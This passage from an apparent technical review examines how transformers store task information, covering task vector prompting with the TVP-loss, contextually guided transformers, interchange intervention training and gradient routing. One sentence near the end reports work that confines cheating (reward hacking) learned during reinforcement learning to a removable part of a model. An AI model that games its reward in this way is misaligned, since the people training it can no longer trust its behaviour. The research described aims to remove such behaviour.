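Yang and colleagues trained a model that can serve as this control. They trained it on the ordinary loss plus a term they call the TVP-loss, which is the error under task vector prompting at a layer they chose beforehand. Eight-layer transformers trained this way can pass the test that ordinarily trained ones fail.

### One training step

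Let $l$ be the chosen layer. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a task $f$ and a prompt with $k$ demonstrations, $[z, x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{k+1}]$.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record the error of its prediction at each input after the first. This gives the ordinary in-context loss.
3. From the same run, save the hidden state at each output $f(x_i)$ after layer $l$. Call it $h_i^l$.
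4. Draw a fresh query $x_{\text{test}}$ and compute $f(x_{\text{test}})$ using the same task.
5. For each $i$, run the model on $[z, x_{\text{test}}]$, overwrite the state at $z$ after layer $l$ with $h_i^l$, and record the error.
6. Add up all the errors and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

As a formula, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\, \ell\big(M_\theta(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) \;+\; \ell\big(M_\theta([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, h_i^l),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big) \Big]$$

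The first term is the ordinary in-context loss, where $P_i$ is again the prompt up to and including $x_{i+1}$. The second is the TVP-loss, where $M_\theta([z, x_{\text{test}}]; h_i^l)$ is the prediction for the fresh query with the saved state $h_i^l$ inserted.

Take the earlier task $w = (2, -1)$, with demonstrations $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 1$, next input $(0,1)$ and fresh query $(3,1)$. A partly trained model might give these invented predictions:

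| Source of the prediction | Input | Correct | Predicted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one demonstration | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt with two demonstrations | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.9 | 0.01 |
| State pasted from the first output | (3, 1) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| State pasted from the second output | (3, 1) | 5 | 4.5 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training would use only the first two rows, which give a loss of 1.01. The combined loss is 2.26. The first demonstration determines only the first weight, and this model treats the second as zero, so it predicts 2 and 6. The loss is therefore lowest when each output holds the best estimate that the demonstrations so far allow. A prompt with 63 demonstrations trains 63 versions of the vector, one at each output.

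### The path of the gradient

The error on a pasted prediction depends on both the layers up to $l$, which produced the vector while processing the demonstrations, and the layers above $l$, which turned it into an answer. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight contributed to an error, runs from the prediction at $x_{\text{test}}$ back through the upper layers that processed the short prompt, then through the pasted vector to $h_i^l$ and the lower layers that processed the long prompt.

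If training instead treated the pasted state as a fixed input, the upper layers could learn to use it, but this loss term would not train the lower layers to produce a better one. Yang and colleagues' method lets the lower and upper layers develop a shared format.

The model trained with the TVP-loss is an imperfect control, because the loss can produce both a compact encoding and upper layers able to read it in a short prompt, and an ordinary model may lack either one. One could separate the two by freezing the lower layers of an ordinary model and training only the upper layers on pasted states. If that worked, the frozen states must already have contained the task information, though perhaps in a form that the ordinary model did not use.

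### Why the query has to be fresh

Attention is causal, so the state at $f(x_i)$ cannot contain the answer to a later query, however the model is trained. The fresh query affects which information is useful to store in that state. If the second term reused $x_i$ as its query, the model could reduce the TVP-loss to zero by copying $f(x_i)$ into the state, without encoding the task.

In the token offset task, a new query can be any of a thousand numbers, so storing the answer for one number would rarely help, whereas the rule works for all of them. In linear regression, an error of a given size in any of the six weights increases the loss by the same amount on average.

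Yang and colleagues describe ordinary task vectors as often entangled with information from input queries. In their prompts, this information can only come from earlier inputs, each of which acted as a query until its output appeared. The TVP-loss doesn't encourage the model to store these details, but it doesn't remove them. They can stay in the state without raising the loss if the upper layers learn to ignore them.

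### Fixing the layer, and the cost of the extra passes

Because $l$ is fixed, the researchers know which layer holds the vector and don't need to search for it after training. In a later experiment with GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model with 36 layers, Yang let the layer vary. She expected different language tasks to suit different layers, so for each prompt she computed the TVP-loss at layers 8 to 15 and minimised only the smallest value. Testing the vector therefore requires a search over layers again.

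She also varied the range of layers and the weight on the TVP-loss, and tested the models on tasks left out of training:

| Layers searched | Weight on TVP-loss | In-context accuracy | Accuracy with task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1 | 45.6% | 34.4% |
| 8–12 | 1 | 45.3% | 34.6% |
| 8–18 | 1 | 46.0% | 32.9% |
| 8–15 | 0.3 | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| 8–15 | 3 | 44.5% | 33.7% |

Tripling the weight lowered both scores, including the one it was meant to improve. Yang suggests over-regularisation, where the added term constrains the model too much. The differences are small, though, and the reported spread comes from repeating the evaluation with three random seeds, so it does not measure how much the scores would change if the model were trained again.

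For the small models, a rough count of operations shows how much compute the extra passes need. With 63 demonstrations, the long prompt has 128 tokens, each of which passes through eight layers. The pasted predictions need 63 two-token prompts. If these all use the same query, they are identical up to layer $l$, so the first $l$ layers need to run only once.

| Chosen layer | Layers that form the vector | Layers that apply it | Extra computation in training |
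|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 86% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 62% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 14% |

A simple implementation that reran every layer for each short prompt would roughly double the computation. Both estimates are slightly high, because attention takes less computation in short prompts. One run on the long prompt produces all 63 vectors, so the short-prompt passes can run in parallel. Ordinary use of the trained model needs no extra computation.

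### Placement in eight-layer models

Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models on linear regression, sinusoidal regression and token offset, placing the vector at layer 1, 3, 5 or 7. They compared each model with an ordinarily trained one after 63 demonstrations, and used 50 prompts per task to obtain the vector.

The ordinary models performed close to chance under task vector prompting. Training with the TVP-loss brought the task vector prompting error close to the in-context error when the vector was at a middle or late layer, but not at the start of the network. In-context error was about the same as in the ordinary models. The results were similar at other prompt lengths.

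Yang's dissertation reports the same pattern for linear regression and for the revised sinusoidal task with a random shift. It describes the match as close even though it plots the errors on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference between two very small errors would be easy to see.

The layer where ordinary training forms a task vector is therefore a poor predictor of where the model could hold one. In linear regression, deeper models had no consistent task vector layer after ordinary training, yet the added loss produced a usable vector at more than one layer. The stable in-context error also fits the earlier argument that a model can predict equally well with or without a compact summary of the task.

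### Why the first layer is too early

A state saved after layer 1 can contain only what one layer is able to compute. In linear regression, that is not enough to determine the task. These models have no positional embeddings, so attention in the first layer can weight tokens only by their content. The state at an output after layer 1 depends on that output and on which tokens came before it, but not on their order. Consider these two prompts:

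$$[z,\ (1,0),\ 2,\ (0,1),\ -1] \qquad\qquad [z,\ (0,1),\ 2,\ (1,0),\ -1]$$

The first demonstrates $w = (2, -1)$ and the second $w = (-1, 2)$. They contain the same tokens and end with the same output, so the state at that output after layer 1 is identical in both. For the query $(3, 1)$, the correct answers are 5 and −1, and no training can make one pasted state produce both.

The state can still hold totals. In both prompts, the inputs add up to $(1,1)$ and the outputs to 1, so the two weights sum to 1. One such equation does little to determine six weights. A longer prompt contains more information even without the pairing, but recovering the weights from it would require working out which input belongs to which output, which one layer is unlikely to do.

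Later layers can recover the order. For example, if a head in layer 1 attends evenly to every available position, the share that goes to $z$ is 1/2 at the second position, 1/3 at the third, and so on. This share differs at each position, so layer 2 can use it to match inputs with outputs, and layer 3 can combine the pairs.

A linear task also allows a shortcut, which may explain why a vector at layer 2 works in the three-layer model. The sum of the inputs so far and the sum of the outputs so far are themselves a valid demonstration. Layer 2 can collect these sums from different points in the prompt to get several equations for $w$.

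Token offset is probably difficult because of the arithmetic. There are only nine possible rules, so unpaired lists of inputs and outputs would nearly always fit just one. But the model receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, and one layer may not be enough to test the rules against them.

Placing the vector at layer 7 leaves only one layer to apply it, but the model can start working on the query in the seven layers before that. In the offset task, it could use those layers to compute the answer under each of the nine rules, and the last layer would only need to select one.

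### How many prompts the vector needs

Yang and colleagues also tested a three-layer model trained with the TVP-loss, with its vector at layer 2, when they varied $N$, the number of prompts used to obtain the vector.

| N | Ordinary training | With the TVP-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | Better than ordinary training, worse than in context |
| 5 | Worse than with the TVP-loss | About as good as in context |
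| 50 | Slightly worse than in context | About as good as in context |

A single prompt was not enough even after training with the TVP-loss, although the loss takes each pasted state $h_i^l$ from one prompt and does not average over prompts.

The most likely explanation is still that the test averages the vectors, as Yang and three of her co-authors did explicitly in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

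A simplified calculation shows why about five prompts could be enough. Suppose the state at layer 2 contained the earlier one-step gradient descent estimate, $\hat w = \sum_i y_i x_i / (n + d + 1)$, for $n$ demonstrations and $d$ inputs. If $\bar w$ is the average of this estimate over $N$ prompts, its expected squared error relative to $\|w\|^2$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\bar w - w\|^2}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{(d+1)^2}{(n+d+1)^2} + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{n(d+1)}{(n+d+1)^2}$$

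The first part is a consistent underestimate of $w$, which averaging doesn't remove. The second is random variation between prompts. With six inputs and 63 demonstrations, the two parts are 1% and 9%/$N$, so the total is 10% for one prompt, 2.8% for five and 1.2% for fifty. Most of the improvement comes from the first few prompts. These figures illustrate the pattern and are not predictions of the real model's errors, because the model might not use this estimate and may not reliably pair inputs with outputs by layer 2.

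The effect of $N$ also weakens a claim in Yang's dissertation, which concludes from the eight-layer results that one vector at a chosen layer encodes the task as effectively as all the demonstrations. Those tests used 50 prompts per task. If the vectors from those prompts were averaged, the pasted vector was computed from 3,150 demonstrations, while the in-context prediction used 63.

A vector from one prompt might work better at layer 5 or 7 than at layer 2 of the small model, because more layers are available to compute it. Yang and colleagues varied $N$ only in the three-layer model, although their formal-language experiments used vectors from single prompts.

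### A usable vector is not necessarily a used one

Task vector prompting measures almost exactly what the TVP-loss trains. A low error on new prompts shows that the model learned to write and read a task vector, and that this ability generalizes beyond its training prompts. But the error could be just as low if the model never used the vector when demonstrations were present.

The TVP-loss leaves that possibility open because, in a full prompt, the query can still attend to every demonstration in every layer. Yang and colleagues compare the placed vector to "an implicit bottleneck architecture", but the bottleneck exists only in the short prompt, where all the task information has to pass through one state.

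The model could even use separate attention heads for the two situations. The first position holds the task vector in the short prompt, but in a full prompt it holds the usual state of $z$, which contains nothing about the task. A head that attends to the first position would therefore supply the task only in the short prompt, while other heads could compute the answer directly from the demonstrations in the full one. Using the same heads for both would probably take less of the model's capacity, so training may favour it, but the loss doesn't require it.

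In the results for $N$, the three-layer model trained with the TVP-loss predicted better in context than from a single prompt's vector, although both predictions had the same demonstrations available. In normal operation, the model must therefore either use something beyond that one vector or use the vector better than it does in the short prompt. For example, it might combine the vectors at several outputs or attend to the demonstrations themselves.

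One good way to measure how much the model relies on the vector would be to edit the encoding while the demonstrations remain in place. An experimenter could first fit a linear map that predicts $w$ from the states at layer $l$, then take a full prompt for $w = (2, -1)$ and shift the states along the direction that raises the second weight by 1. The edit should cover all the outputs, since each has its own version of the vector. If the model uses the encoding, its prediction for the query $(3, 1)$ should rise from 5 to 6, and its prediction for $(3, 4)$ from 2 to 6. If it computes the answer directly from the demonstrations, both predictions should stay about the same.

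Testing two queries matters because a general disturbance could raise one prediction by 1, but it would be unlikely to raise the other by exactly 4. The edit should also start from states the model normally produces, because an inserted vector can work even where none would normally form. Yang et al. found that a language model's later layers rotate vectors inserted at early layers towards directions that favour the relevant answers.

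A second measurement would restrict attention after layer $l$ so that the query could attend only to itself and the latest output. Yang and colleagues propose this as a way to save computation, and point to earlier work that cut computation in pretrained language models by 45% with a similar approach. If the in-context error barely rose, the query would not need the other demonstrations above layer $l$, but it could already have collected information from them in the lower layers. Blocking its attention to them in those layers too would make the test almost the same as task vector prompting, which would again show what the model can do with the vector, not what it does when the demonstrations are available.

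A third option, which needs no intervention, is to check across many prompts whether errors in the vector match errors in the prediction. For example, if the vector in one prompt encodes $(2.2, -1)$ instead of $(2, -1)$, a model that relies on it should predict 5.6 for the query $(3, 1)$. This would be weaker evidence than evidence from the editing test, because a direct calculation from the same demonstrations might produce similar errors.

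Running the same measurements on a model trained without the TVP-loss would show whether the loss had increased reliance on the encoding. Yang and colleagues report better in-context predictions on some unfamiliar prompts, but a change in behaviour alone does not establish greater reliance. The added loss also changes the weights that process the demonstrations, which could alter the predictions even if the query never reads the placed vector.

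## Other training methods that fix where information goes

The TVP-loss makes a task vector usable in an empty prompt, but it doesn't force the model to use that vector when demonstrations are present. Three other training methods fix in advance where some information goes. Contextually guided transformers pass a summary of the context to the later layers through a separate channel. Interchange intervention training penalises the model when a state swapped in from another prompt fails to change its answer. Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which data, so it places abilities rather than the task of a particular prompt.

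| Method | Fixed in advance | What training needs besides ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| TVP-loss | The layer of the task vector | A fresh query from the same task, with its answer |
| Contextually guided transformer | The layer and the part of the hidden state that hold the context | Nothing |
| Interchange intervention training | The hidden state that stands for a chosen variable | A causal model that gives the right answer after a swap |
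| Gradient routing | The part of the network that learns from each kind of data | Labels for at least some of the data |

### A context vector that changes the later layers

Zhmoginov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextually Guided Transformers via Low-Rank Adaptation*, wanted to turn a prompt into a specialised model, so that a user need not run the same prompt again and again. They split each hidden state into a main part $u$ and a context part $c$. Up to a chosen layer $\ell$, the context part can read both parts, but the main part can read only itself. The model then uses the context vector from layer $\ell$ to build linear maps, and it applies one of them before each attention and feed-forward block above that layer:

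$$u \;\to\; u + \delta W(c)\,u$$

The matrix $\delta W(c)$ has low rank, and the model builds it by mixing learned templates in proportions that depend on $c$. Suppose $c$ encodes the task $w = (2, -1)$ and $u$ holds the query $(3, 1)$ followed by an empty entry. One such map can write the answer into that entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

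If $c$ stays fixed, the maps are the same for every later token, and one can merge them into the network's weights.

To make a fixed $c$ work, the researchers added an auxiliary loss:

1. Pick a random position in a training sequence.
2. Save the context vector just before it, at layer $\ell$.
3. Remove everything before that position and run the model on the rest, with $c$ frozen at the saved value.
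4. Measure how well the model predicts the remaining tokens.

The full loss is $\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\eta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with $\eta = 0.5$ in the main experiments. The frozen vector is the only link between the two halves of the sequence. Writing $I$ for mutual information,

$$I(\text{rest};\, \text{start} \mid c) = I(\text{rest};\, \text{start}) - I(\text{rest};\, c)$$

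The data determine the first term on the right. The more information the vector contains about the rest of the sequence, the less the removed tokens could still add.

The TVP-loss tests its vector on one query in an otherwise empty prompt. Here the rest of the sequence can contain its own demonstrations, so the vector matters most for the first predictions after the cut. The cut can also fall in the middle of a number, so the vector then has to carry the digits just before the cut. This may be one reason Zhmoginov and colleagues found irrelevant information in their context vectors. The vectors also varied with position.

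### Does the context vector become stable by itself?

Their main test used sequences of arithmetic examples such as these:

> 154\*709=+07058 | 648\*011=+05920

The asterisk only separates two numbers. The hidden task is a pair of coefficients, here 9 and 8, since $9 \times 154 + 8 \times 709 = 7058$. In general, the first coefficient is between 0 and 10 and the second is between −10 and 10. Neither has to be a whole number, but the answer omits any fractional part. Each sequence contains four tasks with four examples each.

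The models had six layers, with a 64-dimensional context vector taken at layer 4. The researchers froze the vector after two examples of a task, removed those examples from the prompt, and scored the answers in the remaining two examples. They trained each version six times.

| | Ordinary transformer | Context vector, ordinary loss | With auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
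| Accuracy, full prompt | 77.7% | 79.0% | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, frozen vector | – | 15.3% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Change in vector from token to token | – | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Error of a linear fit to the coefficients | – | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Smoothing penalises differences between the context vectors at neighbouring tokens. A constant vector would make that penalty zero, so a second penalty pushes the vectors of different sequences towards being perpendicular.

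Zhmoginov and colleagues conclude that a stable, reusable context vector does not emerge by itself. This agrees with Yang and colleagues, who found weak task vectors after ordinary training. Zhmoginov and colleagues' result also shows that a model can have a dedicated place for the context, connected to every later layer, and still not store a summary there that works when frozen.

However, the frozen test changes two things at once, because it also removes the first two examples. Under the ordinary loss, the main part of the network could have learned to get the task from those examples through attention, and removing them would then hurt performance even if the vector were stable. The test is also not quite zero-shot, because when the model answers the fourth example, it can still attend to the third, which gives one equation for the two coefficients.

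The researchers also looked for ordinary task vectors by transplanting hidden states in the transformer without a context part. The best accuracy was 36.8% at the bar between examples and 40.7% at the equals sign, which they take as a sign that task vectors typically don't emerge in this model. Whether they are right depends on what a model would score with no task information, which the paper doesn't report. If the score counts single characters, I estimate that guessing would get roughly a third of them right, because three quarters of the answers are positive and about 96% have zero as their first digit. The transplants would then have restored almost nothing, and the frozen vector, at 15.3%, would have been worse than no vector. If the score counts whole answers, guessing would get almost none of them right, and 40.7% would indicate a fairly strong task vector. The researchers' conclusion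 fits single-character scoring better.

They also trained eight-layer models on linear regression with 16 inputs, a constant offset and a little noise. When they froze the vector after 5, 10 or 20 examples, the error was close to that of an ordinary transformer given the same examples in its prompt. Each vector came from a single sequence, whereas Yang and colleagues' three-layer model needed several prompts to match its own in-context error, even after training with the TVP-loss.

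Freezing after 5 or 10 examples worked with almost any settings, but freezing after 20 was more sensitive to them. This is probably because the task has 17 unknown numbers. Ten examples leave much of the task undetermined for any method, but after 20 the vector has to store all 17 numbers accurately.

The choice of layer mattered most. The 20-example vector approached the best possible error only at layer 7, the second-to-last. Lower layers did clearly worse, while the number of layers left to apply the vector made little difference. The matrix example shows why one layer may be enough for linear regression. In the arithmetic task, layer 4 of 6 seemed best, although the researchers caution that this comparison needs more runs. The later layers have more to do in that task because they must produce the answer digit by digit. The TVP-loss likewise failed when it placed the vector too early.

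### Training a swapped state to take control

In a contextually guided transformer, the main part can still attend to every demonstration in a full prompt. Interchange intervention training, or IIT, tests what happens when those demonstrations disagree with the stored task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start from a causal model, a small program that solves the problem through named intermediate variables. They assign each variable to a hidden state in the network. In training they apply activation patching, copying the chosen state from a "source" input into the run on a "base" input, and require the output that the causal model gives after the same replacement:

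$$\sum_{b,\,s} \ell\Big(\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{C}, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the causal model, $\mathcal{N}_\theta$ the network, $V$ the variable and $\Pi(V)$ the state assigned to $V$. $\text{IntInv}$ is the output for base $b$ after the swap from source $s$.

For in-context regression, the causal model could have one intermediate variable, the weight vector. It gets $w$ from the demonstrations and multiplies it by the query. Let the state at the last output after some middle layer stand for $w$, and take two prompts:

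- **Prompt A** demonstrates $w = (2, -1)$ with $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 1$. Its query is $(3,1)$, so the answer is 5.
- **Prompt B** demonstrates $w = (0, 1)$ with $(1,0) \to 0$ and $(1,1) \to 1$. Its query is $(1,2)$, so the answer is 2.

If the state from B replaces the one in A, the target becomes $0 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 1$, although A's demonstrations still imply 5. The table compares three hypothetical models. The middle one averages the weights from the two sources.

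| Base prompt | State from | Target | Reads only the demonstrations | Averages the two | Reads only the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Summed squared error | | | 20 | 5 | 0 |

All three could still have a TVP-loss of zero, since a model can handle the short prompt by a separate route. One can think of the TVP-loss as a special case of this method in which the base prompt has no demonstrations and the state moves to a different position.

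IIT therefore requires much more, because to reach zero loss the model has to ignore every other trace of the original task that conflicts with the chosen state. A model that succeeds on new prompts relies on that state when demonstrations are present. It may lose some in-context accuracy if one state can't represent the task as precisely as the demonstrations specify it.

Geiger and colleagues prove that at zero loss the causal model correctly predicts the effect of every such swap. Correct outputs alone don't ensure this, as they show with a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are

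$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

and it outputs "true" when they add up to more than 1. It is right for all four inputs. But if $h_1$ comes from the input (1, 0) and $h_2$ from (0, 1), the sum is only 0.95. The network outputs "false", although both variables should now be true. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 gave the right result. A single training update corrected the other six.

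### What interchange training achieved

IIT's clearest gain was on a puzzle made of four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training set left out certain digits in certain corners, and the test set included those combinations. An image network scored 0% on the test with ordinary training and 93.9% with IIT.

Most of this improvement seems to come from new combinations in training rather than from having each digit in a known place. The successful version also swapped internal states between different corners, which exposed the later layers to combinations that the training images lack. Without those swaps, the network still followed the causal model in 99.5% of interventions on training data, but its test accuracy was 0.09%. Just cutting and pasting the images themselves brought test accuracy to 90.9%.

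Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language transformer, to judge how two sentences relate. They assigned an intermediate variable, the relation between two phrases, to the state above one verb. Accuracy was lower when they chose one of the first few layers, but from layer 6 onwards both accuracy and agreement with the causal model were nearly perfect. Training on recombined sentences gave equally good answers but very low agreement with the causal model after swaps.

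The original loss leaves a gap, because it never swaps states that have no assigned variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that such states still affected the output in small transformers trained this way. They added a "strictness" loss, which replaces an unassigned state $g$ with the one from another input and requires the answer $y_b$ to stay correct:

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \ell\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}_\theta, b, s, g)\big)$$

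Training with the strictness loss produced 16 small transformers in which every tested swap on the validation data had the intended effect, or no effect if the swapped state was unassigned. In the regression example, plain IIT already covers part of what this loss tests, because the base demonstrations vary while the answer must follow the swapped state. The strictness loss would also test the other outputs one at a time.

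More recent work uses the strict version to make transformers with known internal algorithms. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 30 candidate programs to get test cases for a circuit-finding method. Only 8 passed the check that the trained model reproduced the program, so the objective can be hard to satisfy even on small, fully specified problems. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a software library that supports IIT and includes an example that sets it up on layer 8 of GPT-2. *CAuSE* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers that handle several kinds of data, describes IIT as ensuring that a student model mirrors a teacher's internal decisions, which is too strong unless the loss reaches zero. In these examples the algorithm is the same for every input, whereas a task vector has to represent a task that changes with the prompt.

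A related technique, distributed alignment search, uses the same kind of objective to learn which directions in a hidden state to swap, but leaves the network unchanged. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) warns that the objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so the learned swap can change the output more than swapping the whole state does. IIT avoids this problem when the experimenter fixes the swap and training changes only the network. The swap's effects are then real properties of the trained network, but they aren't evidence about what ordinary training would have produced.

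### Gradient routing places abilities in weights

Gradient routing leaves the model's predictions and its loss unchanged and intervenes only in backpropagation. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient along chosen connections by a number that depends on the training example. For example $i$ and a unit $v$ in the network, the modified gradient is

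$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^i_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

where the sum runs over the units that $v$ feeds into. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If $\alpha$ is 0, no learning signal passes along that connection. Suppose two units both contribute to a prediction, but the mask is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The weights that feed the first unit learn from this example, and those that feed the second don't.

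In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient through all but one entry of the hidden states in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output vector for "California" lined up with that entry better than any other token's did. "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not routed them. They could steer the model towards writing about California by adding a single number to the entry. They call this spread to related material absorption. Once training on routed examples has built a useful feature in one place, the model uses it for related examples too, so training on those is less likely to build another elsewhere. The method is sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask strength.

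This experiment comes close to fixing in advance where the activations will carry a concept, but the concept was known before training and had a label. In linear regression, every prompt has a new $w$, so there is no fixed category to route. If all regression prompts were routed to one part of the network, removing that part might remove the ability to do regression. Each prompt's $w$ would still exist only in the hidden states, and routing would not determine whether it formed one compact vector.

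Gradient routing might work better for the upper level of Han and colleagues' sparse regression, where each prompt depends on one of four groups of inputs. An experimenter could label prompts by group and route each group to its own entries at layer 5. If this worked, it would fix where the group information is stored, but the four exact weights could still be anywhere.

Later work has mostly used the method to make abilities removable. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) blocks updates to the weights themselves, because masking the gradient at a unit still lets its outgoing weights learn. Less unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. In models of up to 5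 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to confine cheating learned during reinforcement learning to a part of the model that is then removed.

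## Whether a placed task encoding improves generalisation

On familiar tasks, transformers trained with the TVP-loss predict about as well in context as ordinarily trained ones. Yang and colleagues report a benefit on unfamiliar prompts, where a model with a task vector in a suitable layer usually matched or outperformed the ordinary model. Mittal and colleagues built models in which everything learned from the demonstrations had to pass through one vector, but these generalised no better than standard transformers. A third group got a large improvement from such a bottleneck in a model whose second half had the same form as the process that generated the data. These results can be partly reconciled because inferring a task and applying it to unfamiliar inputs are separate problems, and a better task vector helps mainly with the first.

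### Unfamiliar functions and a change of rule

Yang and colleagues tested eight-layer models with the task vector at layer 1, 3, 5 or 7 on kinds of prompt that never occurred in training. They measured ordinary in-context predictions, with the demonstrations in the prompt and no task vector pasted in.

| Trained on | Tested on | Result with the TVP-loss, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
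| Linear regression | A quadratic function | Slightly better at layers 5 and 7 |
| Linear regression | Logistic labels, outliers or noisy outputs | Equal or slightly better at layer 7 |
| Linear regression | Weights three times as large | Worse |
| Sinusoidal regression | A square root in place of the sine | Better at some layers |
| Sinusoidal regression | Logistic labels, outliers, noisy outputs or tripled weights | Equal or better at layer 3 |
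| Token offset | A new rule from the sixth position on | Clearly better |

The quadratic function squares each input entry before applying the weights. If $w = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, the output is $x_1^2$, so inputs with a first entry of 2 or −2 both give 4. The best straight line through such data is flat, so a model trained on linear functions has no useful slope to find. Always answering 0 gives an expected squared error of 3. Least squares fitted to 63 demonstrations does worse, at about 3.5, because it fits chance slopes in the data. Always answering 1, the average output, reduces the error to 2. A slightly lower error on this test could therefore come from predictions that vary less with the input, so it doesn't show that the model inferred the quadratic rule.

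For sinusoidal regression, Yang and colleagues treat the task as two steps, first $w \cdot x$ and then the sine, and replace the second step with a square root. They take the improvement as a sign that storing the task at a middle layer helps a model handle a modified combination of steps. But the model never saw a square root in training. Even if it inferred $w$ perfectly, it would answer $\sin(1) = 0.84$ where the right answer is $\sqrt{1} = 1$. Whenever $w \cdot x$ exceeds 1, the demonstrations also contain outputs above 1, which no sine can produce. (Half of all inputs make $w \cdot x$ negative, where the square root has no real value, and the paper does not explain how the test handles them.)

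The offset result is the strongest of the three. If the first five pairs follow the rule $3x + 2$ and the later ones follow $2x + 1$, a model that weights all pairs equally needs several of the later pairs before its predictions follow the second rule. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added loss helps the model filter out the earlier, unrelated pairs.

The task may make this easy, because one pair nearly always identifies the rule. A state that records only the rule behind the latest pair would have a low TVP-loss and recover at once from a switch. In linear regression, one pair gives only one equation for six weights, so a model must also use earlier pairs. The offset result may therefore not carry over to tasks that require many demonstrations. It is also unclear why the TVP-loss would favour relying on the latest pair, since a model with ordinary training could use the same solution.

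### Noise, outliers and tripled weights

The tests with corrupted prompts are fairly mild. In the outlier test, each demonstration has a 10% chance of being replaced by the pair $x = 1$, $y = 1$, which presumably means an input of six ones. The correct output for that input is the sum of the six weights, which is 1 on average because each task cluster is centred on a vector with a single 1. With $\sigma = 1/4$, the outlier's output typically differs from the correct one by about 0.6, roughly half the typical size of an output.

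Noise matters most in short prompts. If the noise level of 0.3 is a standard deviation, noise adds about 0.5 to the expected squared error of plain least squares after eight demonstrations, but only 0.01 after 63. Any training method can therefore help only a little at the longest prompts.

The exception is more informative than the small gains. Tripling every weight triples every output, so an exact method triples its prediction. On the direct route described earlier, the model multiplies the demonstration outputs by coefficients that depend only on the inputs, so the coefficients stay in their usual range as the outputs grow. A model that instead relies on a stored task vector has to represent weights far larger than those in training, and its upper layers have to multiply them by the query. If the TVP-loss made models rely more on such a vector, they should do worse on this test.

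That is indirect evidence at best. Sinusoidal models with the vector at layer 3 did not get worse when the weights tripled, but a sine always lies between −1 and 1, so their prompts contained no unusually large numbers. Yang and colleagues themselves attribute the loss of robustness to a large change in the input range. (They list the test as scaled weights, but describe the result as applying when "the weights and inputs are scaled".)

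### How far to trust the gains

Yang and colleagues report most of these results as plotted curves and mention neither error bars nor repeated training with different random seeds. This matters because they compare one ordinary model with four placed ones. If the added loss had no effect and the five models differed only by chance, the ordinary model would be the best of the five one time in five, so at least one placed model would beat it 80% of the time.

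Placing the encoding at layer 7 gives good results on several tests after linear training, but this consistency may be due to chance. The tests presumably use the same trained models, and a model that happened to turn out well would probably do well on several related tests. The best layer also changes with the training task, from 5 or 7 for linear regression to 3 for most of the sinusoidal tests, so someone with a new task would not know which layer to choose.

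The models with the vector at layer 1 are a partial control. They received the same extra loss, but layer 1 is too early to form a usable vector in these tasks. If the extra loss alone caused the gains, these models should improve too. The improvements that Yang and colleagues highlight for the regression tasks are all at later layers, which suggests that the vector itself helps, but this is weak evidence without repeated runs. As of late 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication of these experiments.

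### Hidden Markov models and finite automata

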